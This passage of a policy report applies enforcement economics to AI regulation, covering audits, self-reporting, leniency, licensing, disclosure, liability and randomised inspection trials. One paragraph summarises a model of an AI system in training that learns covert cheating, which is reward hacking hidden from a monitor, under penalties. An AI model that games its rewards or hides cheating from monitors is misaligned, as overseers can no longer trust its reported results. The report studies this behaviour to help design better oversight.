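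A far-sighted agency continues to inspect at a reduced rate because it values what it may learn. Companies know this and cheat less. In the running example, if the information from an inspection were worth 0.5 to the agency, the net cost of inspecting would fall to 0.5 and equilibrium cheating to 10 percent. But Che and colleagues show that the benefit disappears if companies can see the same inspection data as the agency. Their model assumes many companies, each of which rarely gets a chance to cheat. A frontier AI developer would know its own inspection history and could probably learn much about the histories of its few rivals, so the agency's interest in learning is likely to be a weaker substitute for a commitment to inspect.

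### Auditing according to the report

An agency can save money by basing a company's chance of being audited on what it reports. The idea comes from the economics of lending. In a 1979 article, Robert Townsend studied a lender who cannot see a borrower's income without paying to check it. If checks cannot be random, the lender should accept a fixed repayment and check only when the borrower claims to have too little to pay it. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that it is better to check at random, with a probability that depends on the report, because a borrower who might lose a great deal by lying does not need to be checked every time.

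Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple version of the rule. If a false report k brings a benefit B(k), an audit of that report has probability p(k), and a lie that comes to light costs F(k), then lying is worth

B(k) − p(k) × F(k).

The auditor must keep this below what the company would get by telling the truth.

Suppose developers must report whether a new model tested as safe, uncertain or dangerous. A report of "safe" allows an immediate release worth 10 to the developer, "uncertain" allows a restricted release worth 6, and "dangerous" allows no release. The penalty for a false report is 100. To deter a developer with a dangerous model from lying, the agency must audit slightly more than 10 percent of "safe" reports and 6 percent of "uncertain" ones. It doesn't need to audit "dangerous" reports, because a developer gains nothing by falsely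 reporting danger. If 100 models produce 50 safe reports, 30 uncertain and 20 dangerous, the agency needs about 7 audits. If it audited all reports at the same rate, it would need about 10.

The rates must be slightly higher than the break-even point, because at exactly 10 percent a developer loses nothing by lying. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the auditor, and prove that there may then be no optimal policy, only policies that come ever closer to the optimum. They also find that, under certain assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting its rates. One assumption is that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. This assumption fits an agency checking thousands of benefit claims better than one overseeing a handful of AI laboratories.

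### A lower penalty for reported breaches

A company can also report its own breach. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds this possibility to Becker's model. Let p be the chance that the agency examines a company that has reported nothing, s the penalty for a hidden breach, and r the penalty for a reported one. A company that has broken the rule will report it if r is no more than ps. The expected penalty for a breach is therefore the smaller of r and ps, and a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than that.

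The agency should set r equal to ps or just below it, which leaves deterrence almost unchanged. With a 10 percent chance of examination and a penalty of 100 for hidden breaches, it might charge 9.9 for reported ones. A company that would gain 8 from a breach still complies, and one that would gain 12 still commits the breach but now reports it.

However, self-reporting leaves the agency with less to inspect. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would gain enough from breaking the rule to do so. Without self-reporting, the agency inspects 10 companies and finds two breaches on average. With self-reporting, those 20 companies report, and the agency inspects 10 percent of the other 80, or eight. It makes two fewer inspections and learns of all 20 breaches. Risk-averse companies also benefit, because they pay 9.9 for certain instead of facing a one in ten chance of paying 100. Kaplow and Shavell add that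 an early report, for example of a toxic spill, may let someone limit the damage.

The rule makes the commitment problem worse. Once every violator has reported, the eight inspections cover only innocent companies. Kaplow and Shavell note that if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every company they punish for failing to report is innocent. An agency that understood this would be tempted to stop inspecting, but then p would fall to zero and nobody would report.

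The savings also depend on how the agency detects breaches. Self-reporting saves money when the agency would otherwise have to examine companies one by one. But a police officer beside a road watches every passing car, so the police would need just as many officers even if some drivers confessed to speeding. Likewise, an inspector stationed permanently in a laboratory would cost the same whether or not the developer reported its own breaches.

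Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts for self-reporting were often too small. A company that faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 100 will not report a breach to have the penalty halved, since it would pay 50 instead of an expected 10. Even a discount well matched to the average chance of discovery will not persuade companies that know they are unusually hard to catch. If the penalty for reporting is 9.9, a company with a 2 percent chance of discovery will hide the breach, because it then expects to pay only 2.

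### When discovery is very unlikely

Self-reporting can preserve the deterrence that inspections create, but it cannot create deterrence of its own. When the chance of discovery is close to zero, the highest penalty that a company will accept for reporting is also close to zero. A developer with a 2 percent chance of a 1 million dollar fine will accept at most 20,000 dollars. It might report and pay that, which would give the agency information, but a charge that small would not have deterred a breach worth 10 million dollars. If the agency charged the full 1 million dollars for a reported breach, the developer would stay silent.

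Other costs of reporting can make even a complete safe harbour inadequate. Suppose a company loses an amount L in customers and lawsuits whenever a breach becomes known, whether it reported the breach or not. It will then report only if r + L is no more than p × (s + L), which means

r ≤ ps − (1 − p)L.

If p is 10 percent, s is 100 and L is 20, the right-hand side is 10 − 18 = −8, so the agency would have to pay the company 8 to report. Keeping reports confidential reduces L, but it also prevents the public from learning about the breach.

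Processing reports also costs money. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, if an examination costs c, collecting a payment costs d, and the chance of examination is p, self-reporting saves the agency pc − (1 − p)d for each violator. With a 10 percent chance of examination, the agency saves money only if collecting a payment costs less than a ninth as much as an examination, and the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth with a 1 percent chance.

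### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency for conspirators works differently, because each of them can be caught through the others. When the police know that someone has committed a crime, a single confession can end the investigation. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount for confessing should shrink as the police gather more evidence. Their formula for the discount is s(1 − p), where s is the sanction and p is the chance of a conviction. For a sanction of 100, the discount is 90 if the chance of a conviction is 10 percent and 20 if it is 80 percent.

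Cartel authorities go further and often give immunity to the first company to confess, but not to the others. Suppose two developers secretly agree to skip a test, and each expects to gain 30 if the agreement holds. If neither talks, each has a 10 percent chance of paying a penalty of 100, so silence is worth 20. If one confesses first, it pays nothing and gives up the gain, while the other pays 100. If a developer believes there is a chance z that its partner will confess, silence is worth

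(1 − z) × 20 − z × 100.

This is negative once z exceeds one in six, and the developer should then confess before its partner does.

The offer must be limited to the first developer to confess. If both could confess at any time and pay nothing, each could safely wait, because it could still confess after its partner did. Staying silent would then never have a negative payoff, so neither would have a reason to go first.

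Unlike a discount for a lone offender, this scheme can work even when the agency cannot discover the breach by itself. If the chance of a conviction without a confession is zero, silence is worth 30 when the partner also stays quiet, and a developer should confess once it thinks its partner is more than 23 percent likely to do so. The scheme fails if the partners trust each other. Immunity may also encourage a few conspiracies, since a company can join one knowing that it can later confess and receive immunity.

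When a developer acts alone in skipping a test, it has no partner that could report it, but its employees could. Rewarding the first employee to come forward makes discovery more likely, which raises the penalty that the company will accept for reporting the breach itself.

### Licences that failing providers decline

A regulator may be able to make providers reveal whether they meet a requirement before they sell anything. Singh and colleagues imagine a regulator that charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence lets a provider earn an amount that depends on how its model performs on test data, up to a fixed maximum. In a well-designed menu, a provider that fails the requirement does not expect to recover its fee under any licence, while a provider that meets it expects to profit under at least one. Failing providers then choose to stay out, although the regulator never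 learns for certain which ones they are.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of failing test distributions is closed and convex. A test distribution gives the probability of each possible result, and convexity means that any random mix of failing distributions also fails. (A closed set includes its own boundary.)

Many sensible rules do not meet the condition. Suppose a model must fail on no more than 10 percent of questions in English and no more than 10 percent in French. Model A fails on 2 percent in English and 16 percent in French, and model B does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability complies because it fails on 9 percent in each language.

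No menu of licences can handle this case properly, because under any licence the expected earnings of an even mix of A and B are the average of theirs. If the entry fee is 15 and neither A nor B has expected earnings above 15, then neither does the mix, so its provider stays out even though the mix meets the rule as written. If the regulator offers a more generous licence that raises the mix's expected earnings to 16, then at least one of the two failing models must have expected earnings of 16 or more, and its provider will enter.

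Checklists usually have this defect. A provider that fails any one item fails overall, so the failing set is a union of several sets and is seldom convex, even when each item alone would be enforceable. Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator either treat every mix of failing models as failing, which excludes some compliant providers, or replace the requirement with one whose failing set is convex, such as a limit on the weighted average failure rate. In the language example, an average limit of 8 percent would exclude A, B and every mix of them, but admit a model that failed on 1 percent of questions in English and 15 percent in French.

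When the condition holds, standard statistical tests can serve as licences. Singh and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds, in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250, a provider whose model was trained to avoid this shortcut eventually earned the maximum, while one whose model relied on it never recovered the fee. In a separate simulation, a provider that randomly mixed three forbidden distributions got a licence when the regulator tested only against those three, but not when it tested against all their mixtures.

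These guarantees work through incentives alone. They assume that a provider knows how its model performs and cares only about the earnings its licence allows. A developer that enters the market to attract investors or overtake a rival might accept a loss on its licence.

### Gaming repeated audits

Audits after release give a company many chances to adjust what it reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. In the main comparison, an auditor checks four rounds and flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than sampling error would explain. Dishonest companies exaggerate the figure by five percentage points in various ways.

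In Burnat and Davidson's tests, when the auditor published its schedule, even one drawn at random, a company could report honestly in the audited rounds and exaggerate in the rest. The auditor caught nothing in any of 30 runs. When the auditor kept the schedule private, in every run it caught both of the dishonest companies they tested. One exaggerated in every round, and the other reported honestly only in the rounds it guessed would be audited. A company that picks four of 12 rounds at random has a 1 in 495 chance of picking all four audited rounds.

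An agency should therefore announce how often it inspects but keep secret whom it will inspect and when. Companies can then see that cheating would, on average, lose them more than they gain, and they can't time their cheating for when they know no inspection is coming.

A private draw does not help if the company controls the evidence. The auditor's margin for sampling error is about 3 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 cases and nearly 10 for one based on 100. A company that cut its sample to 100 could exaggerate by 5 points in every round without a formal violation. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases to report.

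Repeated audits also produce false accusations. At the usual 5 percent error rate, an honest company that faces four audits has about a 19 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Burnat and Davidson corrected for this by widening the margin, but the auditor then needed an average of 4.2 rounds, instead of 2.7, to catch a company that reported the best of five estimates each time. Their simulation shows which tricks escape detection, but it includes no fines or profits, so it doesn't show whether a real company would find those tricks worthwhile.

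### Detection without deterrence

A company caught in one breach may also change its product just enough that the regulator has to catch it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct and a company that can redesign its conduct after each sanction. Because the sanctions are limited, there are three possible outcomes: the company complies from the start, it causes harm until the regulator recognises what it is doing, or it keeps redesigning indefinitely.

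Suppose a harmful practice earns a company 10 a month, and each detection costs it 15 in fines and redesign. If the regulator takes three months to recognise each new version, the company earns 30 between detections and carries on. If better monitoring cuts the delay to two months, the company still earns 20 and carries on. The regulator now handles six cases a year instead of four, but the public suffers just as much harm. Redesigning stops being worthwhile only when the delay falls below a month and a half.

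Jin and colleagues find such a threshold in their model. Below it, spending more on monitoring can create work without reducing harm. If the company uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises. Human review can also limit enforcement. If an agency's staff can review 100 alerts a month and 90 of those are false, they can confirm only ten violations, however many more the software finds. Reducing false alarms may then matter as much as detecting more violations.

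Penalties can also teach AI systems themselves to hide misconduct. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg 2026) models an AI system in training that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that a task is impossible. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, covert cheating becomes more attractive than open cheating once the gain from being detected less often exceeds the loss from concealment. On tasks that the system knows are impossible, honest work earns nothing. If cheating and concealment each lower the system's payoff by 5 percent of the reward, the penalty stops cheating on those tasks only when the monitor catches more than 90 percent of covert cheating.

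Rewarding honest reports can discourage covert cheating, but the reward must exceed what covert cheating would earn. If the monitor catches half of covert cheating, the reward for a report must be more than 40 percent of the reward for solving the task. The developer must also check some reports, or the system may call difficult tasks impossible. In some simulations, systems kept cheating covertly when the reward for reports was introduced at the same time as the penalty, but rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. The model's predictions have largely not been tested on real language models. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and found that solutions that passed a visible test but failed hidden ones were less common under heavier penalties.

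## Models of disclosure and required procedures

Audits and self-reporting depend on some chance that an agency will inspect. In theory, companies may also reveal what they know without any inspection, because customers draw conclusions from a company's silence.

### Unravelling

Suppose many developers have each measured the safety of their own model on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Customers pay more for safer models.

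If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume that each model scored 50, the average. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Only developers between 0 and 50 would stay silent, so customers would lower their assumption to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then publish too, the average of the silent would fall to 12.5, and so on. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 would still be silent. A developer with score t is indifferent between publishing and silence only if t equals t/2, the average of everyone below it, which is true only at zero.

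Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a version of the unravelling result in 1981. If it held for AI, a disclosure mandate would be pointless, because every developer with anything good to report would already have reported it. But it relies on several assumptions that often fail for AI.

One assumption is that customers can check what a developer publishes. If they can't, every developer will claim a score of 100 and customers will go back to assuming 50. Burnat and Davidson point out that outsiders often cannot reproduce an AI provider's safety claims. A penalty for false claims would help, but only if somebody could detect enough of them to satisfy Becker's condition.

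Customers must also understand the scores and react when one is missing. Suppose a third of them read nothing into silence and go on assuming 50, and the price reflects the average opinion. The developer that is indifferent then has a score of

t = (1/3) × 50 + (2/3) × (t/2), or t = 25.

A quarter of developers disclose nothing, and the inattentive customers overrate them by an average of 37.5 points. Even attentive customers may not pay for safety if the harm falls on someone else. A shop that uses a model to answer shoppers' questions loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model for a cyberattack.

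A regulator can respond when a company discloses nothing, even if customers don't. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that companies that decline a voluntary outside audit may be riskier than those that accept, so an agency could inspect them first.

The assumption that fits AI worst is that everyone knows the developer has a score. Suppose 75 of 100 developers have tested their models and 25 have not, and customers can't tell which are which. Unravelling then stops at a score of 33. The developers that stay silent are the 25 without a score, whose models would average 50, and the 25 that scored below 33, whose models average about 17. Together they average 33, so a developer with that score gains nothing by publishing it. A third of the developers that ran the test can hide a bad result by letting customers think they never ran it.

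A mandate to publish every result would expose those developers, but it could also discourage testing. When publication is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so customers will value its model at 56 on average, compared with 33 if it doesn't test. If the law required it to publish every score but not to test, customers would know that a silent developer had not tested and would value its model at 50. Testing would also bring an average of 50, so the developer would save money by not testing. The law would therefore need to require testing as well as publication.

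### Rules that require planning

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulations by the stage of a company's work that they target. A technology standard prescribes what the company does, such as fitting a particular filter. A performance standard limits the company's output, such as the amount of pollution. Management-based regulation, which this report calls a required procedure, requires the company to analyse its risks, write a plan to control them and usually follow the plan. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set their own safety limits at each point, and keep records of their checks.

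A performance standard is practical if the government can measure outcomes cheaply. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, the government can work out one good method and prescribe it. Coglianese and Lazer's case for required planning is strongest when the government can do neither. Meat inspectors, for example, cannot see or smell microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has been shipped. Meat plants also differ too much for one method to suit them all.

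Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. The worst outcomes are rare disasters, which no regulator can measure in advance. The few frontier developers work in similar ways, but Coglianese and Lazer also count variation over time as a difference that weakens technology standards. A law that named a particular test could be out of date within a year, while a duty to identify risks and test for them would still make sense.

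Whether a regulator has to enforce the planning, the follow-through or both depends on the company's own interests. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs C, and carrying out the plan brings the company a net gain of M, which can be negative. The company learns M only after planning. It faces an expected penalty of P₁ if it doesn't plan and P₂ if it plans but doesn't follow through.

| Does planning pay for itself? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
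|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Follow-through |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the case in the second row. It requires companies to plan how to use less of these chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80 percent of facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though they might have done some of these without the law. Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is probably the most common.

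Requiring companies to act on what their planning reveals, without enforcing the planning itself, can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer describe a company with a one in ten chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would earn it 1 million dollars. Planning is then worth 100,000 dollars on average. If there is also a one in ten chance that planning will reveal a change that costs the company 2 million dollars, and the regulator would force the company to make it, planning loses 100,000 dollars on average, so the company prefers not to plan. An AI developer could have the same reason to avoid a test whose result might oblige it to delay a release.

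### When plans become paperwork

The main objection to required planning is that companies will produce documents and change nothing. Coglianese and Lazer's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a thorough safety plan costs a developer 1 million dollars to write and 5 million to carry out. The developer will do both only if the expected penalty is more than 6 million for having no plan (P₁) and more than 5 million for ignoring one (P₂). If those penalties are instead 2 million and 100,000, the cheapest course is to write the plan and ignore it, for a total of 1.1 million.

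Higher penalties don't solve this if the regulator can't recognise a bad plan. The developer could spend $100,000 on a thin plan that commits it to nothing expensive, and then follow it faithfully. Companies can also falsify their records, as a critic of the food rules warned. Coglianese and Lazer add that a company that never lies may still leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially those that would be expensive to fix. Companies are allowed to write their own plans because they know more than the regulator, but this also makes it easier for them to hide things.

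They reply that required planning works only under certain conditions. If a company gains nothing from planning or from following its plan, the regulator must be able to judge both. It needs access to the data behind the plan, staff who can tell whether the plan follows from the data, and a way to check what the company does afterwards. Penalties for false data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurements help. Approving plans in advance can also help, though this is expensive when a rule covers 15,000 chemical facilities. It might be manageable for a handful of AI developers.

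How often inspectors must visit depends on what they need to see. An annual visit can establish that a food company has installed a refrigerator, but not that it cleans its work surfaces when no inspector is present. Similarly, an annual visit to an AI company can establish that it has equipment to protect a model from theft, but not that staff investigate strange test results carefully during the rest of the year.

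The rule is also hard to word. Inspectors can't tell when a company has broken it if it requires only "appropriate" procedures, but specifying every step removes the flexibility that made planning attractive.

Early American experience with the meat rules supports the concern about expertise. Inspectors were present in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a company was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete analysis of hazards. Salmonella still became roughly 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Other changes may explain part of that decline, but the decline suggests that even badly enforced planning can do some good.

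### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance adds a customer who might notice what the regulator misses. A vendor sells an AI system to a business, which builds it into its operations and then finds it costly to switch to another vendor. The model proceeds in four steps:

1. A law or purchasing rule sets a minimum level of auditability, meaning how open the product is to inspection.
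2. The vendor chooses its auditability and how much to spend on reducing harm.
3. The customer sees both choices, adopts the product if it meets the minimum, and decides how closely to monitor it.
4. Harm occurs or does not, and the regulator can impose a penalty only if there is usable evidence.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Auditability | 0.2, the required minimum |
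| e | The vendor's reduction in the chance of harm | Chosen by the vendor |
| m | The customer's monitoring | Chosen by the customer |
| θ | The chance of harm if the vendor does nothing | 0.6 |
| s | The cost of switching vendors | 9 or 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure from independent audits | 0 or 1 |
| λF | The scale of the penalty when there is evidence | 1 |
| κ | The customer's loss if harm occurs | 1 |
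| δ | The share of that loss recoverable with evidence, before switching costs | 1 |

The chance of harm is q = θ − e, but never less than zero. With the example's values, the probability that usable evidence exists is

p = 1 − exp(−t − m),

which is 18 percent if the customer does no monitoring. The vendor chooses t and e to minimise

t²/2 + e²/2 + λF × q × (p + Δ),

where the first two terms are the costs of openness and of reducing harm. The customer chooses m to minimise

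m²/2 + κ × q × (1 − δp/(1 + s)).

The last term shows why lock-in matters. Evidence is useful to a customer that can threaten to leave or demand compensation, but the threat isn't credible when switching costs are high. The customer therefore monitors less and finds less evidence, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm.

| Setting | Monitoring, m | Harm reduction, e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
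| High lock-in (s = 9), no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching (s = 1), no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching (s = 1), independent audits (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

With high lock-in, evidence exists in only about a fifth of cases, so preventing harm saves the vendor only about a fifth of the full penalty. The vendor therefore stops at a prevention level of 0.23, although society would want 0.60. Auditability is 0.2 in all three settings because vendors never exceed the requirement. A regulator that checked only whether vendors met it could not distinguish the setting with no harm from the one with the most.

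Burnat and Davidson recommend both audits and portability, which makes switching easier, but in this example audits reduce harm more. Even if switching cost nothing, the equations would still give expected harm of 0.21. Independent audits with a Δ of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm even with high lock-in. However, Δ measures effective exposure, and an auditor that depends on the vendor for access or future business adds little to it. Mandatory incident reports enter the equations in a similar way, and they too count only to the extent that they reach the regulator in a usable form.

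The model optimistically assumes that the customer can see how much the vendor has done to reduce harm, even though the regulator needs evidence to prove it. A business buying access to a frontier AI model usually has little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims.

### Liability still needs evidence

Burnat and Davidson also consider charging the vendor whenever harm occurs, much as strict liability, the nearest legal equivalent, would. They conclude that such a charge creates incentives that do not depend on detection the vendor controls. In their example with high lock-in, a charge of 0.42 would eliminate harm without independent audits.

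This is true in the equations because they assume that someone always notices the harm and traces it to the vendor. If victims can do this for only one harm in four, the same charge has the effect of a charge of 0.105, and expected harm falls from 0.37 to 0.28 instead of to zero. If victims need the same evidence as the regulator, which exists in only 18 percent of cases once the customer stops monitoring, the charge would have to be about 2.3. The vendor would then also control part of the evidence for liability, which would give it another reason to keep its product closed.

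Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that outcome-linked liability is a stylised benchmark. Even the European Union's revised product liability rules, which do not require proof of fault, require a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The claim holds best for obvious harms that victims can trace without the vendor's help. A patient given dangerous dosing advice by a chatbot may still have the conversation on a phone, but if someone uses a model to help build a weapon, the only record of the model's role may be in the developer's logs.

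Liability can fail even if every harm is traced. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that taxes on harm do not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. In the earlier liability example, a precaution costing 50 million dollars saved 100 million in expected damages. A developer that wrongly believed the precaution was only a fifth as effective would expect to save 20 million and would skip it.

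Guerreiro and colleagues propose a required procedure in which the regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or must undergo a limited trial, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society. In practice, its success would depend on the regulator seeing honest results from a trial that resembles real use.

### Weak rules for downstream companies

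A rule can also change the behaviour of companies it does not cover. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025; a version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular market. Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, gives the example of a medical software company that uses a large developer's model to summarise doctors' notes.

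In the simplest version, the developer raises safety from zero to b₀ and the downstream company then raises it to b₁. Safer products sell better, so revenue equals b₁, and here the two companies split it equally. The developer's profit is

b₁/2 − b₀²,

and the downstream company's is

b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose a law requires the downstream company to ensure safety of at least 0.49, a standard the product already meets. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the downstream company to meet the standard. The downstream company complies because it still earns slightly more than it spends, and final safety falls to 0.49.

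| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream minimum of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

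Laufer and colleagues work through the minimum of 0.49 and the pair of minimums in the last row, and the other figures follow from the same formulas. Any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes this product less safe, and minimums at the lower end of that range reduce safety the most. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved.

A strict downstream rule raises safety, but it leaves the downstream company with no profit and close to quitting. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company would do more if it could rely on the other, and the law provides that assurance. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

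The effect does not depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that when companies invest in performance as well as safety, some weak downstream rule backfires whenever both companies would invest in both without regulation. Bargaining over revenue did not prevent this in their simulations, but regulating the developer alone never caused it. They leave open what happens when several developers compete, since downstream companies might then switch to one that did more of the safety work. Laufer also says that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would be the best way to enforce a minimum.

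The model assumes that a regulator can measure the product's safety and punish any shortfall severely. If the developer cuts its contribution to zero because it expects the regulator to enforce the downstream minimum of 0.49, but the regulator cannot measure safety, the downstream company adds only the 0.25 that maximises its profit. The product is then half as safe as it would have been without the rule.

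## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments in other fields

Many of these models assume that a regulator receives honest measurements, or that companies respond sensibly to the risk of an inspection. Researchers have tested both assumptions by changing the rules for randomly chosen factories, villages or taxpayers and leaving them unchanged for the rest.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

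In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to commission an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, although the required measurements would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements they reported.

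The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and enrolled all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They changed the audit system in four ways for about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, and the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

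Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent of factories exceeded the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to pick one that passes without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings were false passes.

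The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Under it, 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers', so some cheating continued. Several firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

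Pollution was also lower at factories under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below those at the other factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly those furthest above the limits.

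Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing the work. If factories still did the hiring, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not afford to take the measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution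 at factories under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the rise. A law that copied only the random assignment would not necessarily produce the same results.

Each year about 30 percent of the factories filed no audit, and the reform made no clear difference. The researchers found signs that especially dirty factories under the old system were among those that did not file. They also warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years. According to the development blog GlobalDev, the regulator adopted the new design in early 2015. The old conflict of interest reappeared when factories in Surat installed devices that measure emissions continuously.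 The factories chose and paid the vendors, and the regulator's checks showed that the devices were recording incorrect measurements.

### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

In a concurrent experiment, the same team tested whether Gujarat's regulator simply needed to inspect more often. They doubled the inspection rate at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the worst polluters. Half the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

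The researchers then used the trial to estimate a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is a serious point against purely random audits, although it comes from a fitted model rather than a direct comparison. The regulator's information about pollution was also poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

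Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a firm's chances of survival.

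Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims because companies' own injury logs would have misled them. Inspectors often find a log incomplete and order the company to keep a fuller one, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. After the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

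The California study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't know the full list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they had to build a comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion about whether to visit the firms on their list. For these reasons, a Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

Between 2001 and 2010, a federal programme used a lottery to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and 13,251 of them entered the study. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, slightly too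 often to meet the usual standard of 5 percent.

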